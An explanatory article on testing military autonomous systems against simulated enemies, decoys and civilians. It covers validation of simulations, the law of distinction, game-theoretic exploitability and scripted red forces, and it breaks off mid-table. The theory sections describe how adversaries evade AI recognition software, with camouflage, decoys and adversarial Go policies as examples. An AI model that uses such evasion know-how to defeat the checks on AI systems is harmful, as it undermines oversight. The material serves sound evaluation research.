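# Simulated enemies, deception and civilians in tests of military autonomous systems

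## What stands in for the enemy and for civilians in a test

Armed forces test new equipment before they issue it, to find faults and to predict how it will perform in combat. Prediction is harder for autonomous systems, which pursue a goal without continuous human control, because their performance depends on how the people and vehicles around them look and behave. Testers cannot use real enemy soldiers, and they cannot fly an unproven targeting system over a town under fire to see whom it selects. They therefore use stand-ins such as computer programs, soldiers playing the enemy, trucks disguised as missile launchers, inflatable decoys, actors and photographs.

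The system under test is the equipment whose performance a test measures. The blue force uses that system, and the red force plays the enemy with people, software or mocked-up weapons. A neutral control team, which militaries often call the white cell, sets up the scenario, enforces the safety rules, decides which simulated shots hit and halts play when something goes wrong. It also decides how much freedom the red force has. A scripted red force follows rules or a timeline fixed beforehand, so it does not adapt to what the system under test does. In free play, red commanders choose their own actions within the limits of the scenario.

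One invented example is a small, unarmed reconnaissance drone with a daylight camera and a thermal imager. Its software finds and labels people and vehicles in the images, then sends those it labels as military to an operator as proposed targets for an artillery strike. The operator approves or rejects each one. The enemy it will face hides mobile rocket launchers in farming country with a few small towns.

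### From software to the test range

The drone goes through developmental testing, in which engineers look for faults and fix them, and then operational testing, in which typical users try it under realistic combat conditions before the army fields it. Both stages use live testing, with real people and real equipment, virtual testing, with real people in simulators, and constructive testing, with simulated people operating simulated equipment. The American Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises testers to begin with mostly constructive testing and add virtual and live testing as the system matures.

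The drone first flies in a computer simulation. If the developers cooperate, the simulation runs the same software that the real aircraft will carry. The enemy is a computer-generated force, meaning simulated soldiers and vehicles controlled by software. Here it consists of half a dozen launchers that drive down farm tracks, fire, and pull in under trees. Petty (2003) explains in *Benefits and Consequences of Automated Learning in Computer Generated Forces Systems* that designers want such forces to follow the enemy's doctrine and still look plausibly human. A decoy is a simulated launcher-shaped object whose heat is set by a programmer. The bystanders are simulated farmers and shoppers who walk and drive along set routes. These routes are based on someone's idea of the local pattern of life, the regular movements and activities of people in a place.

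Constructive simulations can often run faster than real time, so the team can fly the drone thousands of times in different weather and light. But the Department of Defense guidebook cautions that some decision software works properly only at real-time speed, and running it faster can make the simulation unrealistic. Other testers show the drone's recognition software stored pictures of people and vehicles. Under the Department of Defense's 2024 manual for AI-enabled systems, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation*, they keep one set of pictures away from the developers.

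In the virtual stage, an operator sits at a copy of the control station and judges the nominations as they arrive. An officer in the next room may steer the red launchers from a console. The officer can notice that the drone always approaches from the west and move the launchers accordingly, if the control team permits it. Runs now take as long as real missions, so the team gets only dozens of them. The villagers are still software, since having people play them would mean staffing three hundred consoles.

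The next method mixes real flight with simulation. The team loads the drone's software into a cheap substitute aircraft and flies it over an empty range while a computer feeds the software simulated launchers at chosen map positions. The guidebook describes a progression of such substitutes, from physics models through small drones such as the RQ-23A TigerShark to the X-62A, a fighter converted for research. Documents on testing use "surrogate" both for these platforms, which replace the system under test, and for threat surrogates, which replace enemy weapons.

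Threat surrogates come into full use when the finished drone flies in a live developmental test. Army trucks with tubes and canvas on the back, and perhaps a heater under the hood, stand in for launchers. The decoys are inflatable. A few range employees in ordinary clothes and some parked cars represent civilians. Everyone keeps to a timetable because engineers need the trucks to do the same thing each day to compare flights.

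The operational test is the last stage before fielding. A regular artillery unit operates the drone. A company of soldiers plays the enemy, using its own nets, decoys and tactics, and the control team referees because nobody fires real shells at the company. Forty role players live in a mock village for a week. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) allows testers to model threats and targets when they cannot get the real ones, as well as scenarios too large or too dangerous to stage. The blue commander's screen may therefore show a whole red brigade when only one company is actually in the field. The enemy company can surprise the blue force, but the villagers mostly cannot, because the test team has told them where to stand and when.

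### When a stand-in is close enough

Testers need a way to decide whether a simulated launcher resembles a real one. The US Department of Defense divides this question into verification, validation and accreditation, which it defines for all of its models in *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024). Verification checks a model against its developer's specification. If the specification has launcher crews take cover within four minutes of firing, verification establishes that the simulated crews do so. Validation establishes how accurately the model represents the real world for a specific intended use, which here means checking whether the enemy's crews take cover within four minutes. A model can pass verification and still be wrong about the enemy. Accreditation is the official certification that the model is acceptable for its intended use.

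Because a model is judged for a "specific intended use," the Department of Defense manual on models in operational tests treats it as potentially valid in some conditions and invalid in others. The launcher model might be good enough to estimate how often the drone spots moving vehicles in open fields by day, but useless for a town at night. The manual also bars testers from validating a model with the same data they used to build it, and requires them to compare simulated results with live results under matching conditions.

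Checking a model against live data works well for engine heat, which testers can measure with a truck and a thermal camera, but badly for the decisions of an enemy crew in a future war. Where live data do not exist, testers may turn to expert review, comparison with more detailed models, or sensitivity analysis, which means varying an assumption to see how much the result changes. They must then discuss the results together with their limits, and the lack of data may rule out accreditation.

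The Department of Defense instruction also gives the final say on what counts as accurate to the Defense Intelligence Agency for foreign forces, the Defense Health Agency for medical models and each service for its own forces. It makes the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency responsible for terrain. It names nobody for civilian populations, so no designated institution can reject a simulated market crowd as unrealistic, as one can with a simulated launcher.

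### Who counts as a civilian

Distinction is the duty in the law of armed conflict to tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former. The basic rule is Article 48 of *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, cited here in the International Committee of the Red Cross's edition. By June 2025, 175 states had ratified it, according to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States signed it in 1977 but has not ratified it, though it accepts distinction as customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

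Combatants are the members of a party's armed forces, except medical personnel and chaplains. Article 50 defines civilians as everyone outside the armed forces and a few related groups, such as organized resistance movements. The presence of some fighters in a town does not change the civilian status of the other residents.

A person's conduct can change whether they are protected from attack. Under Article 51, a civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities loses protection only for as long as the participation lasts. The treaty doesn't define "direct part", so it is open to argument whether the term covers a teenager who watches a road for one side or a driver who brings that side food. A combatant gains protection once he is out of combat (*hors de combat*). Article 41 covers anyone who is in the enemy's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or cannot defend himself because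 of wounds or sickness, provided he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape.

Article 50 also requires that, if there is doubt whether someone is a civilian, "that person shall be considered to be a civilian." Article 52 has a similar presumption for buildings that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship.

An image shows little of what makes a person or vehicle a lawful target. At fifteen hundred meters, a thermal camera shows the same warm shape for a man lying behind a mortar to aim it and a man lying there with a stomach wound. A man with a rifle may be a farmer guarding sheep. Article 44 of Additional Protocol I obliges combatants to distinguish themselves from civilians while they attack or prepare to attack, but at other times a soldier may look like anybody else. Where the nature of the fighting prevents combatants from distinguishing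 themselves, they keep their status if they carry their arms openly at the critical moments. Vehicles are also hard to classify by appearance, because a truck that hauls grain in the morning becomes a military objective if it hauls rockets in the afternoon.

Enemies deliberately add to the confusion, often lawfully. Article 37 permits ruses of war such as camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. It prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by feigning civilian status, surrender or wounds, but some enemies may do so anyway.

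A trial tests how the drone applies the presumption of civilian status only if the scenario includes people whose status is unclear from the air. Scoring these cases takes care. Suppose the drone nominates a man in work clothes as a target only because he is walking near a launcher, and the role player's card identifies him as a fighter. The nomination matches the card, but the images gave no good reason to set the presumption aside.

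### From the test to the war

A test team uses a drone's performance against stand-ins, such as trucks with tubes on the back, to infer how it would perform in war. That inference holds only if the stand-ins resemble the people and things they replace in every respect that affects the result.

Repeating a test does not make its stand-ins more like real enemies or civilians. The Department of Defense manual distinguishes statistical uncertainty, which comes from random variation and shrinks as the team collects more samples, from systematic uncertainty, which comes from unknown but constant errors and does not shrink with more samples. Ten thousand runs against an unrealistic enemy can therefore produce a very precise but wrong result. Stand-ins can introduce systematic errors by leaving out situations, leaving out responses, or building in wrong assumptions about who is a civilian.

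A test score is an average of the success rates in different situations, weighted by how often each one occurs, so leaving a situation out can distort it. Suppose the drone's nominations are correct 95 percent of the time over open fields and 60 percent of the time in towns, and four fifths of the test encounters are in fields. The score is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 60 = 88 percent. If four fifths of the encounters in the war are in towns, the same drone gets 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 60 = 67 percent. Had the team never flown over a town, it would have reported 95 percent without learning of the lower rate there. Design of experiments, the statistical planning of which conditions to test, how often and in what order, protects against much of this, but only for conditions that somebody thought to list, which may not include a column of refugees on tractors.

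Enemy responses that a test leaves out can change the success rates themselves. After losing two launchers, an enemy crew may work out that the drone's software looks for hot engines. The crew then parks in barns, lights stoves inside its decoys and moves only in heavy civilian traffic. The drone's 95 percent success rate over open fields falls, although the fields, the launchers and the drone are the same as in the test. A scripted red force cannot adapt this way. Soldiers in free play can, but they have a week to learn instead of a year, and the control team may forbid them to use barns for safety reasons. In game theory, the opponent behavior that does the most damage to a given system is called the best response to it, and a test may include nothing close to it.

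Wrong assumptions about who is a civilian distort the score in another way, because scorers compare the drone's nominations with labels based on those assumptions. In a simulation, a programmer labels every person, and in a live test each role player has a card. If the scenario's designers assumed that young men who ride motorcycles in pairs and carry radios are fighters, every nomination of such a pair counts as a success. A developer who improves the drone's score will then make it better at nominating young men on motorcycles, even though people in the district may ride motorcycles to work.

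## Theory: why a fixed opponent overstates performance

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, gives a compact way to describe an enemy who adapts. Let p stand for the system under test and m for the opponent's behavior. V(p, m) is the system's average performance against that behavior. A scripted test holds the opponent to one behavior, m₀, and so estimates V(p, m₀). An opponent who learns about the system moves toward the m that makes V(p, m) smallest, which is the best response. Whatever script the testers pick,

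V(p, m₀) ≥ min V(p, m),

where the minimum covers every behavior open to the opponent, including the scripted one.

Some invented numbers show how far apart the two sides can be. Suppose the reconnaissance drone detects a launcher with probability 0.9 in the open, 0.5 under nets and 0.3 when the crew mixes it in with decoys. The script has crews stay in the open 80 percent of the time, use nets 15 percent of the time and use decoys 5 percent of the time. The drone scores

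0.80 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.81.

The system scores 0.30 against an enemy who always uses decoys. It scores only 0.48 against an enemy who has just begun to learn, and who now leaves launchers in the open 20 percent of the time, puts them under nets 30 percent and uses decoys 50 percent. The crews can learn this without understanding the software, just by noticing which launchers come back.

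Running the script more times shrinks the random error but not the gap between 0.81 and 0.30. After 100 runs, the 0.81 has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way at the 95 percent confidence level. After 10,000 runs the margin is 0.8 points, but the gap is still 51 points. Extra runs do help if the team reports results for each tactic separately. About 5 of the first 100 runs involve decoys, too few for a useful estimate, while 10,000 runs include about 500, enough to estimate the 0.30 to within 4 points.

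A scripted score can also lead an army to buy the wrong drone. A competing drone might detect launchers with probability 0.7 in the open, 0.6 under nets and 0.55 among decoys. It scores 0.68 on the script, less than the first drone, but against an enemy who always uses decoys it scores 0.55 to the first drone's 0.30. Game theorists measure this weakness as exploitability. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) defines it as the game value, which is the result a perfect strategy guarantees, minus what the actual strategy gets against the opponent's best response. If no drone could guarantee more than 0.55, the first drone's exploitability would be 0.25 and its competitor's zero.

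Developers can widen the gap unintentionally. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that evaluation against fixed opponents in games with hidden information can reward brittle players that exploit one opponent's quirks but remain easy to beat. If the scripted crews always park on the north side of a hedge, software trained against them will learn to look there, and its score will rise for a reason unrelated to how the real enemy behaves.

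Researchers have measured the same effect in the board game Go. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, studied KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human. Its developer had trained it on positions from a known attack, and the defended version never lost to the original attacking program. When the researchers let the attacker train against the defended version, it won 92 percent of games, using 8 percent as much computing power as the defense had taken. The attackers that first beat KataGo lose even to amateurs, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). Skilled red players who follow doctrine are therefore not necessarily the opponents who do a system the most damage.

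An enemy can push the drone below 0.30 by choosing a tactic for each situation. Suppose half the flights are by day and half by night, and nets hold the drone to 0.8 by day and 0.2 by night, while decoys hold it to 0.2 by day and 0.4 by night. The averages are still 0.5 and 0.3, but an enemy who uses decoys by day and nets by night holds the drone to 0.20. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines vulnerability to an attacker who picks the most damaging option for each input, and uses it as a ceiling because no mixture of the same attacks does more damage on average.

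### Why the worst case may be too harsh

A real enemy is weaker than a perfect opponent because a launcher crew has limited training, fuel and time, and no copy of the drone's software to practice on. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who build AI in industry and concluded that security research is "often too generous with the attacker," for example in assuming that outsiders can query a model far more often than most companies allow. They also found that all six kinds of attack they examined were possible in practice. Their respondents worked for companies, and an army that recovers a crashed drone may get more access to its software than a company's attackers usually do. Still, the general point applies to military tests. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible,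 and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) treats attackers without constraints as more useful for sanity checks than as realistic threats, since they can typically get past any defense.

Worst-case performance also leaves out information about how strong a player is. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess player who loses to one clever line of play with a player who always resigns. Both are as exploitable as a player can be, though the first is obviously better. The researchers propose measuring how hard it is to learn to beat each player, for example by how much training an opponent needs.

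Performance can also be measured by the attacker's cost of evading detection, as *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) does for detectors of fraudulent websites and messages. Two quite different types of detector had the same median cost, and greater accuracy did not raise it as long as low-cost ways to evade them remained.

A sensible launcher crew weighs the burden of each tactic as well as the risk of detection. On the same scale as that risk, and again with invented numbers, the burden is 0 for staying in the open, 0.10 for nets and 0.35 for decoys, which the crew's side has to buy, haul and inflate. Adding burden to risk gives totals of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.65, so the crew uses nets and the drone detects half the launchers. That is well below the script's 0.81 and well above the worst case of 0.30. If decoys become cheap enough to reduce their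 burden to 0.25, their total falls to 0.55 and the crew switches to them. The drone's detection rate then drops to 0.30, although the drone has not changed.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) uses costs to argue that most businesses should not pay for robust models, which are harder to fool but usually less accurate on ordinary cases. If every error costs the same and training is free, a robust model is worthwhile only when it gives up less accuracy than the ordinary model's accuracy multiplied by the share of cases that are attacks. For example, if the ordinary model is 95 percent accurate and 1 percent of cases are attacks, the robust model must be at least 94.05 percent accurate.

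This argument is good for a company that rarely comes under attack, but it is weaker in war, because the enemy chooses what share of cases are attacks and will raise it if the attacks work. If the enemy alternates between open ground and decoys, the steadier of the two hypothetical drones is the better choice once decoys make up more than about 44 percent of cases. Enemy crews who learn that decoys save launchers have good reason to use them more often than that.

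Enemies also make mistakes, and planners can allow for them. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) compares two defenses in a computer-security game, one built for a perfectly calculating attacker and one for a noisy attacker. The second did slightly better against a range of confused and error-prone attackers. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes a different compromise from poker research, in which the opponent follows a fixed strategy with some probability and otherwise plays rationally against you. If the drone's testers think the enemy will follow the script with probability 0.9, the expected score is 0.9 × 0.81 + 0.1 × 0.30, or about 0.76. If they think the probability is 0.5, it is about 0.56.

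Someone still has to choose that probability, and estimating it from the enemy's observed behavior is risky. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) points out that an opponent may mislead you about its habits at first, then exploit the strategy you build on them. A crew that parks in the open for a month may be careless, or it may be trying to mislead the people who write the test script.

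### The plausible set and who chooses it

A more cautious answer is to drop the single probability, list the behaviors the enemy could plausibly adopt and report the system's worst result against any of them. If M is that list, this result is the minimum of V(p, m) for m in M.

*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) shows why a defender's best guess about an attacker is a poor basis for planning. In its example, an attacker can strike port A, with a 30 percent chance of success, or port B, with a 60 percent chance. A successful attack on an unprotected port would kill 1 million people. The defender can protect one port heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, which cuts the deaths to 200,000 at either port. Based on the defender's information, the attacker should choose B, so the obvious plan is to protect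 B heavily.

Now suppose the attacker can scout B beforehand and learn whether an attack there would work. Four times in ten it would not, and the attacker turns to A. Protecting B alone then saves 540,000 lives on average, and protecting both saves 576,000. The right plan depends on what the attacker can find out, which the defender may not know. Brown and Cox therefore recommend working with an "uncertainty set" of all the attack probabilities consistent with what the defender knows, and choosing the plan with the smallest worst-case expected loss over that set.

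With this method, the dispute is over what belongs on the list, M. The drone's figure is 0.50 when M contains only open ground and nets, and 0.30 when decoys are added. Lengthening the list can lower the figure but never raise it, so anyone who needs the drone to pass has an incentive to keep the list short. Brown and Cox also distrust experts' probabilities for what adversaries will do. Listing what an enemy could do requires less of experts than estimating how likely each action is, though they can still miss something.

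In the United States, official scenarios largely determine which enemy actions tests include. Under the Department of Defense's 2024 manual for AI-enabled systems, testers build their independent test data from "pre-existing scenarios," such as those used in defense planning. The manual directs them to concentrate on the system's performance and the environment when they validate a simulation, and its guidance on validation does not mention the opponent's decisions. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which has the final say on foreign forces, also influences which enemy actions are tested. However, the manual requires live-fire testing, which examines a system's survivability and lethality, to include evasion, meaning deliberate attempts to deceive the AI.

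Red teams, groups that attack a system to find its weaknesses, can add to the list of threats used in testing. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) names camouflage, concealment and deception among the ways to attack an Air Force AI system without breaking into its computers, and says testers can check the system against threats that red teams have uncovered. The list depends on how good the red team is and how much time it has. It also goes out of date, which is one reason for the continuous testing and threat assessment that the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, called for in 2024.

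Whoever draws up the list should publish it with the score. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), on AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change, holds that a study of one fixed attack on one fixed defense cannot support a claim of robustness to an attacker who knows the defense or can keep trying. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) argues similarly that, for AI that pursues goals over many steps, test evidence supports a claim about the fielded system only as far as the tested version, conditions, sample and measures match real operations, and that narrow claims are easier to support than broad ones. The invented test could support the claim that the system detects at least half the launchers of an enemy who has nets but no decoys, but it could support "detects 81 percent of launchers" only if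 the enemy behaves as it did in the test.

### Civilians who react

Civilians do not choose their behavior to defeat the drone, so the inequality does not apply to them, and a test with scripted villagers may overstate or understate the drone's performance. But civilians do react to the drone. They hear the engine, remember earlier strikes, and run, freeze, gather in a cellar or hide under trees. The test measures V(p, c₀), where c₀ is the scripted behavior, while performance in war is V(p, c(p)), where c(p) is how people behave with that drone overhead.

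Suppose the drone wrongly nominates as targets 1 in 100 people who are walking, 5 in 100 who are running and 8 in 100 who are crouching under trees. In the script, 95 percent of villagers walk, 4 percent run and 1 percent crouch, which gives about 1.2 wrongful nominations per 100 people. If the sound of the engine causes 35 percent to run and 25 percent to crouch, leaving 40 percent walking, the figure more than triples to about 4.2.

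Civilians' reactions can also reduce wrongful nominations and still leave civilians in danger. If everyone goes indoors, these nominations fall almost to zero, but an operator who sees an empty street may approve a strike on a launcher parked beside a full cellar. An enemy who understands these reactions can also exploit them by moving launchers while families are running.

*Towards Safe World Models* recommends describing the operating conditions for this kind of test "without inventing an attacker," and considering rare and worst-case behavior as well as the average. For the drone, testers would list the ways people might react and measure the error rate for each. The highest rate shows which reaction puts people in most danger, but not how many people will react that way.

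### The size of the gap

Theory does not predict the size of the gap between a system's performance against the script and its performance in war. A drone that detected 30 percent of launchers whatever the enemy did would have no gap, and the 51 points in the example come from numbers chosen to make the arithmetic clear. The real gap depends on how unevenly a system performs across enemy behaviors, how much of the hardest behavior the script already contains, and how quickly and easily the enemy can learn. It could even be negative if the scripted enemy is harder to beat than a clumsy real one. A launcher crew has fewer chances to learn than the Go attackers, who could practice against a frozen copy of their opponent for as long as they had computing power. The crew learns from a handful of strikes, some of which kill the people who would have learned from them, and the drone's software may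 change in the meantime.

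## Scripted red forces and how experts judge them

Whoever writes the red force's script decides which enemy behavior a test contains. The writers usually start from doctrine, the principles an armed force publishes about how it fights. For a battery of rocket launchers, they write a template that sets the number of vehicles, the distance between them and the order in which they move. The software copies the template onto the map as often as the scenario requires.

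Doctrine leaves out much of the detail a program needs. The National Research Council's *Modeling Human and Organizational Behavior* (1998), a review of how military simulations represent people that the Defense Department requested, called doctrine a good place to start because military leaders have agreed on it and written it down. But it found that doctrine covers individual tasks in too little detail, and that real forces depart from it, sometimes on purpose "to confound an enemy's expectations." It recommended watching real units on real exercises. An army can do that with its own soldiers, but a developer modeling a foreign army has to rely more on intelligence reports and on officers who have studied that army.

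### How a script runs

*A Testbed for Automated Entity Generation in Distributed Interactive Simulation* (Gonzalez, Mullally and colleagues, 1990) describes the parts a computer-generated force needs. A physical model moves each vehicle at believable speeds and keeps it on the ground. Terrain reasoning finds routes, obstacles, cover and lines of sight on a digital map. Another part tracks the other vehicles, and a behavior model uses this information to choose the next action.

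The behavior model is often a finite-state machine, a program that is always in exactly one of several states and changes state when a trigger occurs. *Calculated Moves* (Toubman, 2020), a Leiden University thesis on simulated air combat, gives the example of a fighter that, in the state "patrolling", turns toward point B when it nears point A, and back toward A when it nears B. If its radar detects an opponent, it switches to "engaging" and the patrol rules stop applying. The simulation checks every rule 50 times a second, and when several apply at once, only the one with the highest priority takes effect. A behavior tree does a similar job by arranging possible actions in branches, which the software checks in a set order.

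Jones (2003), in *Thinking Opposing Force (OPFOR) for Joint Conflict and Tactical Simulation (JCATS)*, built a red squad that fights in a simulated village using only a few rules. Human operators normally moved the red soldiers in this simulation. The squad holds some buildings and has to delay a blue force, which advances on a fixed script. Each red soldier begins in a guard state. When he spots a blue soldier, he switches to a firing state and shoots. The squad leader watches where the blue force is. Once blue soldiers cross a line that the designer has drawn on the map, the leader changes state and follows a preset path to another building. His soldiers periodically check his position and follow when he moves. A soldier may also retreat on his own if the threat to him passes a threshold, which depends on how much experience the designer has given him. He shoots any blue soldier he sees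 on the way.

Jones admitted that it was a stretch to call this enemy "thinking," but found it very difficult to build anything more sophisticated with the simulation's existing tools. The leader leaves only if blue forces cross the line, so a blue commander who discovered it could halt just short and shell the building without making him move. He also wouldn't react to a reconnaissance drone circling overhead, because none of his rules cover drones.

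### From SIMNET to AFSIM

Developers used semi-automated forces in the 1980s for SIMNET, a network of American tank simulators whose crews fought on a shared virtual battlefield. Software drives the vehicles in a semi-automated force, and a human operator can take over. Gonzalez and colleagues explained that software had to play the enemy because few people knew enemy doctrine well enough to crew a simulator, and there would probably be no simulators of enemy vehicles. The software that the contractor BBN had built by 1989 needed so much supervision of individual vehicles that the operator could hardly play the enemy commander.

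Its successor, ModSAF, let operators assign doctrinal tactics from a library to a platoon or company, which then carried them out automatically. According to Petty, one personal computer could run about a battalion. JSAF, which the services used for joint experiments, and the Army's OneSAF came from the same line of development.

The Army still uses OneSAF. In November 2025, a joint venture of Engineering & Computer Simulations (ECS) won a six-year, $127 million contract to lead its development, according to Halldale's *$127M Deal Advances US Army Simulation Program* (2025). ECS says the program has more than 200 users and lists testing and evaluation among its purposes. For training, the Army is building a cloud-based simulation, Next Generation Constructive, to replace its older constructive systems, according to Ryan's *CPE ST3 Welcomes New Product Manager for Next Generation Constructive*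 (2026).

The Air Force Research Laboratory's counterpart is AFSIM. Its main users are the Defense Department's buyers, analysts and researchers, according to DSIAC (2023), a department information center. Simulated units in AFSIM can act on what their own sensors perceive, so they can be mistaken about where the opponent is, according to the laboratory's handout, *Advanced Framework for Simulation Integration & Modeling* (2022). Jones's village would have benefited from this feature. DSIAC's *Agenda JMUM 20260605* (2026), the program for a June meeting of defense simulation users, includes talks on AFSIM by Air Force and Army staff. *Simulation for Artificial Intelligence Modeling and Assessment* describes a testbed that Southwest Research Institute, a nonprofit contractor, built in AFSIM to develop and assess AI that supports human decisions.

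The National Academies' *Behavioral Modeling and Simulation* (2008) helps explain the variety of programs. It warned against simulations meant to serve every purpose, most of which had failed at great expense. Its classic example was JSIMS, a joint training system that took six years and between 2 and 5 million lines of code. A second committee wrote the report to follow up the 1998 study, because the Defense Department still needed tools based on validated models of behavior.

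### What testers gain and lose with a script

Suppose the drone's developers want to know whether new software finds launchers better. They can fly the old and new versions against the same scripted launchers and attribute any difference beyond chance to the software. If the launchers had learned something between the two sets of flights, nobody could tell whether the software or the learning had caused the difference. For this reason, Petty regards learning forces as a poor fit for analysis, which depends on repeatable runs and on isolating causes. Scripts also let planners stage exactly the cases they need, such as twenty launches from under nets in fog.

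When a scripted crew does something odd, an analyst can trace the action to a rule, and the rule to a passage of doctrine. Reinisch, Ruther and colleagues (2024), in *Computer-Generated Forces Team Behavior within Air Combat Simulations*, want the decisions of red fighter teams to be similarly traceable. Their software would record the reasons for each decision so that instructors can review them with the pilots afterwards. They expect simulated fighters trained by trial and error to be harder to interpret and to need extensive verification. Their own design is more flexible than a simple script because it estimates the opponents' intentions and makes a new plan when the risk to the team grows too high, but it still chooses from tactics that people have stored in advance.

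Fixed rules also make an enemy's timing easy to learn, just like its usual parking places. By 1998 military users were already unhappy with this kind of behavior, and the National Research Council panel gathered from them that simulated forces needed to be less predictable, so that trainees could not game the simulation. The panel also wanted variety that came from reasoning about the situation as well as from chance. Chance is easy to add, for example by letting launcher crews drive off at any time between two and ten minutes after firing instead of always at four. This makes their timing harder to predict, but a crew that has lost two launchers to drones still leaves within the same range of times as a crew that has lost none. In the next run it starts again from the same rules, with no memory of the losses.

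A scripted red force can surprise blue only in ways that its writers thought of. This especially limits deception, where timing depends on what the other side currently believes. A script can put an inflatable launcher in a field, but a human deceiver might wait until blue's drone had found two real launchers nearby, so that a third looked likely. To copy this, the writers would have to give red an estimate of what blue has seen and rules for exploiting it. They also have to update the script as the real enemy's tactics change.

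### Urban Resolve

These limits matter most in a city, where an enemy has many places to hide. Between 2003 and 2007 the US Joint Forces Command ran Urban Resolve, an experiment in a simulated Jakarta, to explore how American forces might fight in cities around 2018. Giannias, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Large Scale Pattern of Life Simulation for Real-Time Applications*, report that it simulated 120,000 civilians and 1,100 enemy combatants. Human operators had about 250 aircraft, ground sensors and other assets to find the combatants among the civilians. The simulation ran on more than 300 computing nodes at two supercomputing centers.

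JSAF, which supplied the red force, came from a tradition of simulating tank battles in open country. Haskell, Volkert and Dufault, who worked on the red side, reported in *Red Force Modeling in JFCOM Experiment Urban Resolve* (2004) that heavy combat vehicles in the streets spent much of their time dodging small civilian cars, because the civilian traffic software did not account for the combat vehicles. The computers also fell so far behind that a vehicle could go many seconds without an update, miss its turn and hit a building.

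As a stopgap, the team let red vehicles use the civilian traffic software, which spread the columns over several kilometers. At first, when the lead vehicle reached a junction, the ones far behind it also headed for the next road, straight across country. The team fixed this by having the software join the separate roads into one route. The spread also helped red, because the civilian cars in between made the columns harder for blue's sensors to recognize. Red infantry blended in the same way by using a routine for wandering crowds, so part of red's concealment came from software shortcuts. To build a roadblock, soldiers milled about at the spot until an operator made the barbed wire appear. Haskell and colleagues cared mainly that the red force gave blue's sensors the right "signature," which was sensible for an experiment on finding an enemy. That standard would be riskier in a test of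 recognition software, which might learn to recognize the milling and miss soldiers who were actually stringing wire.

People made the red side's decisions, with its leaders planning and operators from the armed services running the units as subordinate commanders. The operators reported through a chat program because nobody on the red side could see the whole battlefield. Vehicles hid in garages and warehouses or moved in small groups among civilian traffic. Air-defense crews switched on their radars for up to 30 seconds and then drove to prepared hiding places. Red's leaders based these tactics on recent wars, modeling infantry on Chechen insurgents and air defenses on the Serbian forces of the late 1990s.

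Because operators steered the red force by hand, the results depended on them. They arrived with uneven knowledge of the software and of ground tactics, and took a crash course while also helping to train the blue side. Red's leaders at first spent more time coaching them than planned, though this problem eased over time. Blue did well in an early session, perhaps partly because a red operator was still learning the software.

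### Experts as judges

Someone has to decide whether the red force behaves like an enemy, regardless of whether software or an operator controls it. The usual method is face validation, in which experienced people judge whether the behavior seems right. In a Turing-style test, named after the computer scientist Alan Turing, an observer tries to tell the software from people. Toubman classes both as informal methods because they rely on experts' subjective evaluations.

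Gonzalez and colleagues set a Turing-style standard in 1990. The behavior that other simulators on the network received from a simulated vehicle had to be indistinguishable from that of a simulator with people inside. But they expected no simulators of enemy vehicles and few people able to crew them, so the comparison would mostly be with friendly crews. A simulated enemy tank that met the standard would be free of obvious software glitches but might still drive like an American tank.

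The National Research Council panel found that developers often treated experts as their main source for a model's missing numbers. It said experts should be "the alternative of last resort" because their judgments are biased and imprecise. It also warned that it may be impossible to adequately demonstrate the validity of some models.

Toubman's thesis includes a careful attempt to make expert judgment more systematic. Toubman wanted to know whether software could generate red fighter tactics good enough for training pilots. The comparison started with four behavior models that professionals had written by hand, each controlling a team of four red jets. A learning method called dynamic scripting then produced four counterparts from the rules in those models, plus variants with altered values, such as a left turn instead of a right turn. It gave more weight to rules that led to wins. Each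 red team trained in 40 simulated fights against one scripted blue formation and 40 against another. In early trials the generated jets sometimes wavered between attacking and defending. That may have worked well against software, but it looked so unlike a human pilot that Toubman changed the method to produce finite-state machines.

Sixteen serving Dutch F-16 pilots and one former pilot then flew against the red teams in simulators, in groups of four, without knowing which teams the software had generated. Five other F-16 pilots, all qualified weapons instructors, watched recordings of the fights and rated nine statements about red's behavior. They rated the first eight from 1 for "never" to 5 for "always", and the last from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Toubman had developed the statements with four former instructor pilots. They had first tried to define observable events that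 would mark good or bad behavior, but could not find satisfactory ones, so the scale relied more on the assessors' judgment.

| Statement about the red team | Hand-written, mean score | Machine-generated, mean score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced blue to change its tactical plan | 3.04 | 3.25 | Equivalent |
| Forced blue to change its rules for firing missiles | 2.07 | 2.33 | Equivalent |
| Came close enough that blue had to reckon with it | 3.18 | 3.92 | Different |
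| Threatened blue while blue was firing | 2.26 | 2.71 | Undecided |
| Responded to blue's positions | 3.29 | 3.42 | Equivalent |
| Responded to the area blue's missiles could reach | 2.75 | 3.33 | Different |
| Flew in a physically realistic way | 3.82 | 3.70 | Equivalent |
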